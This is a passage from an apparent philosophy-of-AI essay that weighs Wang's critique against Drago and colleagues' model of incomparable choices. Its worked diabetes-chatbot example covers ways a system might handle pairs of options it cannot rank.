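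The other approach is to keep every option that no alternative dominates, a set known as the Pareto front. Wang argues that this cannot identify incomparability either, because two options on the front may be incomparable, equally good, or easy to rank. For example, a shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or may be unable to rank them, but neither bundle dominates the other in either case. People can also easily rank many pairs on the front. They would choose preventing an atrocity over eating a piece of cake, even though preventing the atrocity does not dominate, since the cake tastes better.

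This is a sound objection to using the Pareto front as a test for incomparability, but it does not apply to the model by Drago and colleagues, which gives ties and incomparability separate probabilities. In that model, a tie is most likely at differences of (0, 0), incomparability at (3, −3), and a preference at (10, −1), even though neither option dominates in the last two cases. The model can also pass the small-improvement test, as it does for the diabetes judge.

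Wang could reply that the model only predicts what a person would say. Wang accepts that a system might learn from human data to label choices as hard, but considers this very different from weighing the objectives and finding the choice hard. The distinction may affect whether people trust such a system, but a developer who wants a chatbot to stop and ask the patient needs only the prediction. Wang also concedes that the difference between people and machines is not a fault in itself, since nobody expected older software to find choices hard.

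Wang's criticism does apply to the usual next step, in which Drago and colleagues pass the learned objectives to standard multi-objective methods that search for policies on the Pareto front. Suppose one diabetes answer scores 9 for accuracy and 3 for kindness, and another scores 3 and 4. Each scores higher on one objective, so both are on the front. But the judge prefers the first at every weight in her range, so a system that treated the two as an open choice would ignore her preference.

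With two objectives, the developer can keep that preference by setting $\gamma$, which has to be fixed anyway, at $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The weights on the learned objectives then range from 0% to 100%. For the predictions to stay the same, the learned objectives must be the two ends of her range, which are the utility functions that give accuracy 50% and 70% of the weight. One answer then dominates another on the learned objectives exactly when it is better under both of her utility functions. The front therefore contains an answer only if she prefers no other available answer to it.

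Wang's own proposal follows the same logic. An agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all chose the same option, the agent would prefer it, and if they disagreed, it would treat the choice as hard. Wang does not test this design and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model.

Wang's agent would also treat too many choices as hard. Compare answer A, at (7, 3), with a version at (6.8, 3.3). When accuracy has a weight of 50%, the second has the higher total, 5.05 against 5.0. At 70%, the first does, 5.8 against 5.75. The reward models therefore rank them differently, although most readers would call the answers about equal. Drago and colleagues avoid this with a separate score for ties, which is the highest score when the differences are small. A developer could give Wang's agent a similar threshold.

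Drago and colleagues' approach needs "incomparable" labels, and Wang doubts that developers can collect good ones. People would have to tell incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, which Wang thinks takes conceptual training that few have. Relying on a few trained experts would make the data unrepresentative. Wang's doubt is reasonable if people are given a button labelled "incomparable". But in the gift-card experiment, some people treated ties and incomparable options differently without anyone explaining the concept. Developers could also use the small-improvement test to infer incomparability from ordinary comparisons.

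### Acting on an unranked pair

The system still has to handle pairs that the model identifies as incomparable. The model gives only a probability of incomparability, so the developer first has to choose a cut-off. In the diabetes example, the system can rule out A, which leaves A+ and B.

Sending both answers is the simplest response. This works when the user asks for a draft, such as a cover letter, because they can read two versions and keep one. It works less well for the man with diabetes, because the gentler answer can't spare him the blunt list of complications once he has read it.

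The chatbot could instead describe the difference and ask whether he wants the figures now. His reply is better evidence than any annotator's label, because he may easily rank two answers that an annotator cannot. But asking interrupts him, and the interruptions become more frequent as the model flags more pairs. Some systems cannot ask at all. Wang notes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its own purpose and could be dangerous.

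A developer can also keep a set of policies and let someone choose among them once. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donor livers across the United States and recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, and transport distances, among other outcomes. They set aside the rules that did worse than another and left policymakers to choose among the rest. A formula then ranks the patients, so nobody has to settle the trade-off again each time a liver arrives. A clinic could likewise choose how blunt its chatbot should be, but that single setting would apply to every patient, including those who would have asked for something different.

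The simplest response is to pick arbitrarily, since the judge would accept either A+ or B. The chatbot should pick only once per conversation, though, because picking again for every message could give the man a blunt reply followed by an evasive one. An agent on a long task should also remember which options it has passed over, to avoid the money pump.

The system should look for a compromise before it tosses a coin. An even chance of A+ or B has an expected value of 5.75 on one of the judge's utility functions and 5.85 on the other. An answer with 6 for accuracy and 6 for kindness is worth 6.0 on both, so she should prefer it to the toss. The compromise that Levi's rule excluded, with 5 for accuracy and 6.5 for kindness, is no better than the toss on either function.

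Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona but not for weightier decisions, such as the one faced by a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. People in his position often deliberate until they come to prefer one option, changing their priorities in the process, which Wang calls resolving a hard choice. No known technique lets AI agents revise their objectives as people do, and agents that can modify their own rewards do so under rules that people designed.

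Wang sees some reasons to build agents that could resolve hard choices. If we ever hold agents accountable for what they do, we would have little to hold them accountable for if they settled hard choices by coin toss. But an agent that revises its objectives might adopt ones its developers did not intend, and its choices would be harder to explain. Also, if the chatbot came to value accuracy more after deliberating over one patient, it would bring that priority to the next, who might want the gentler answer.
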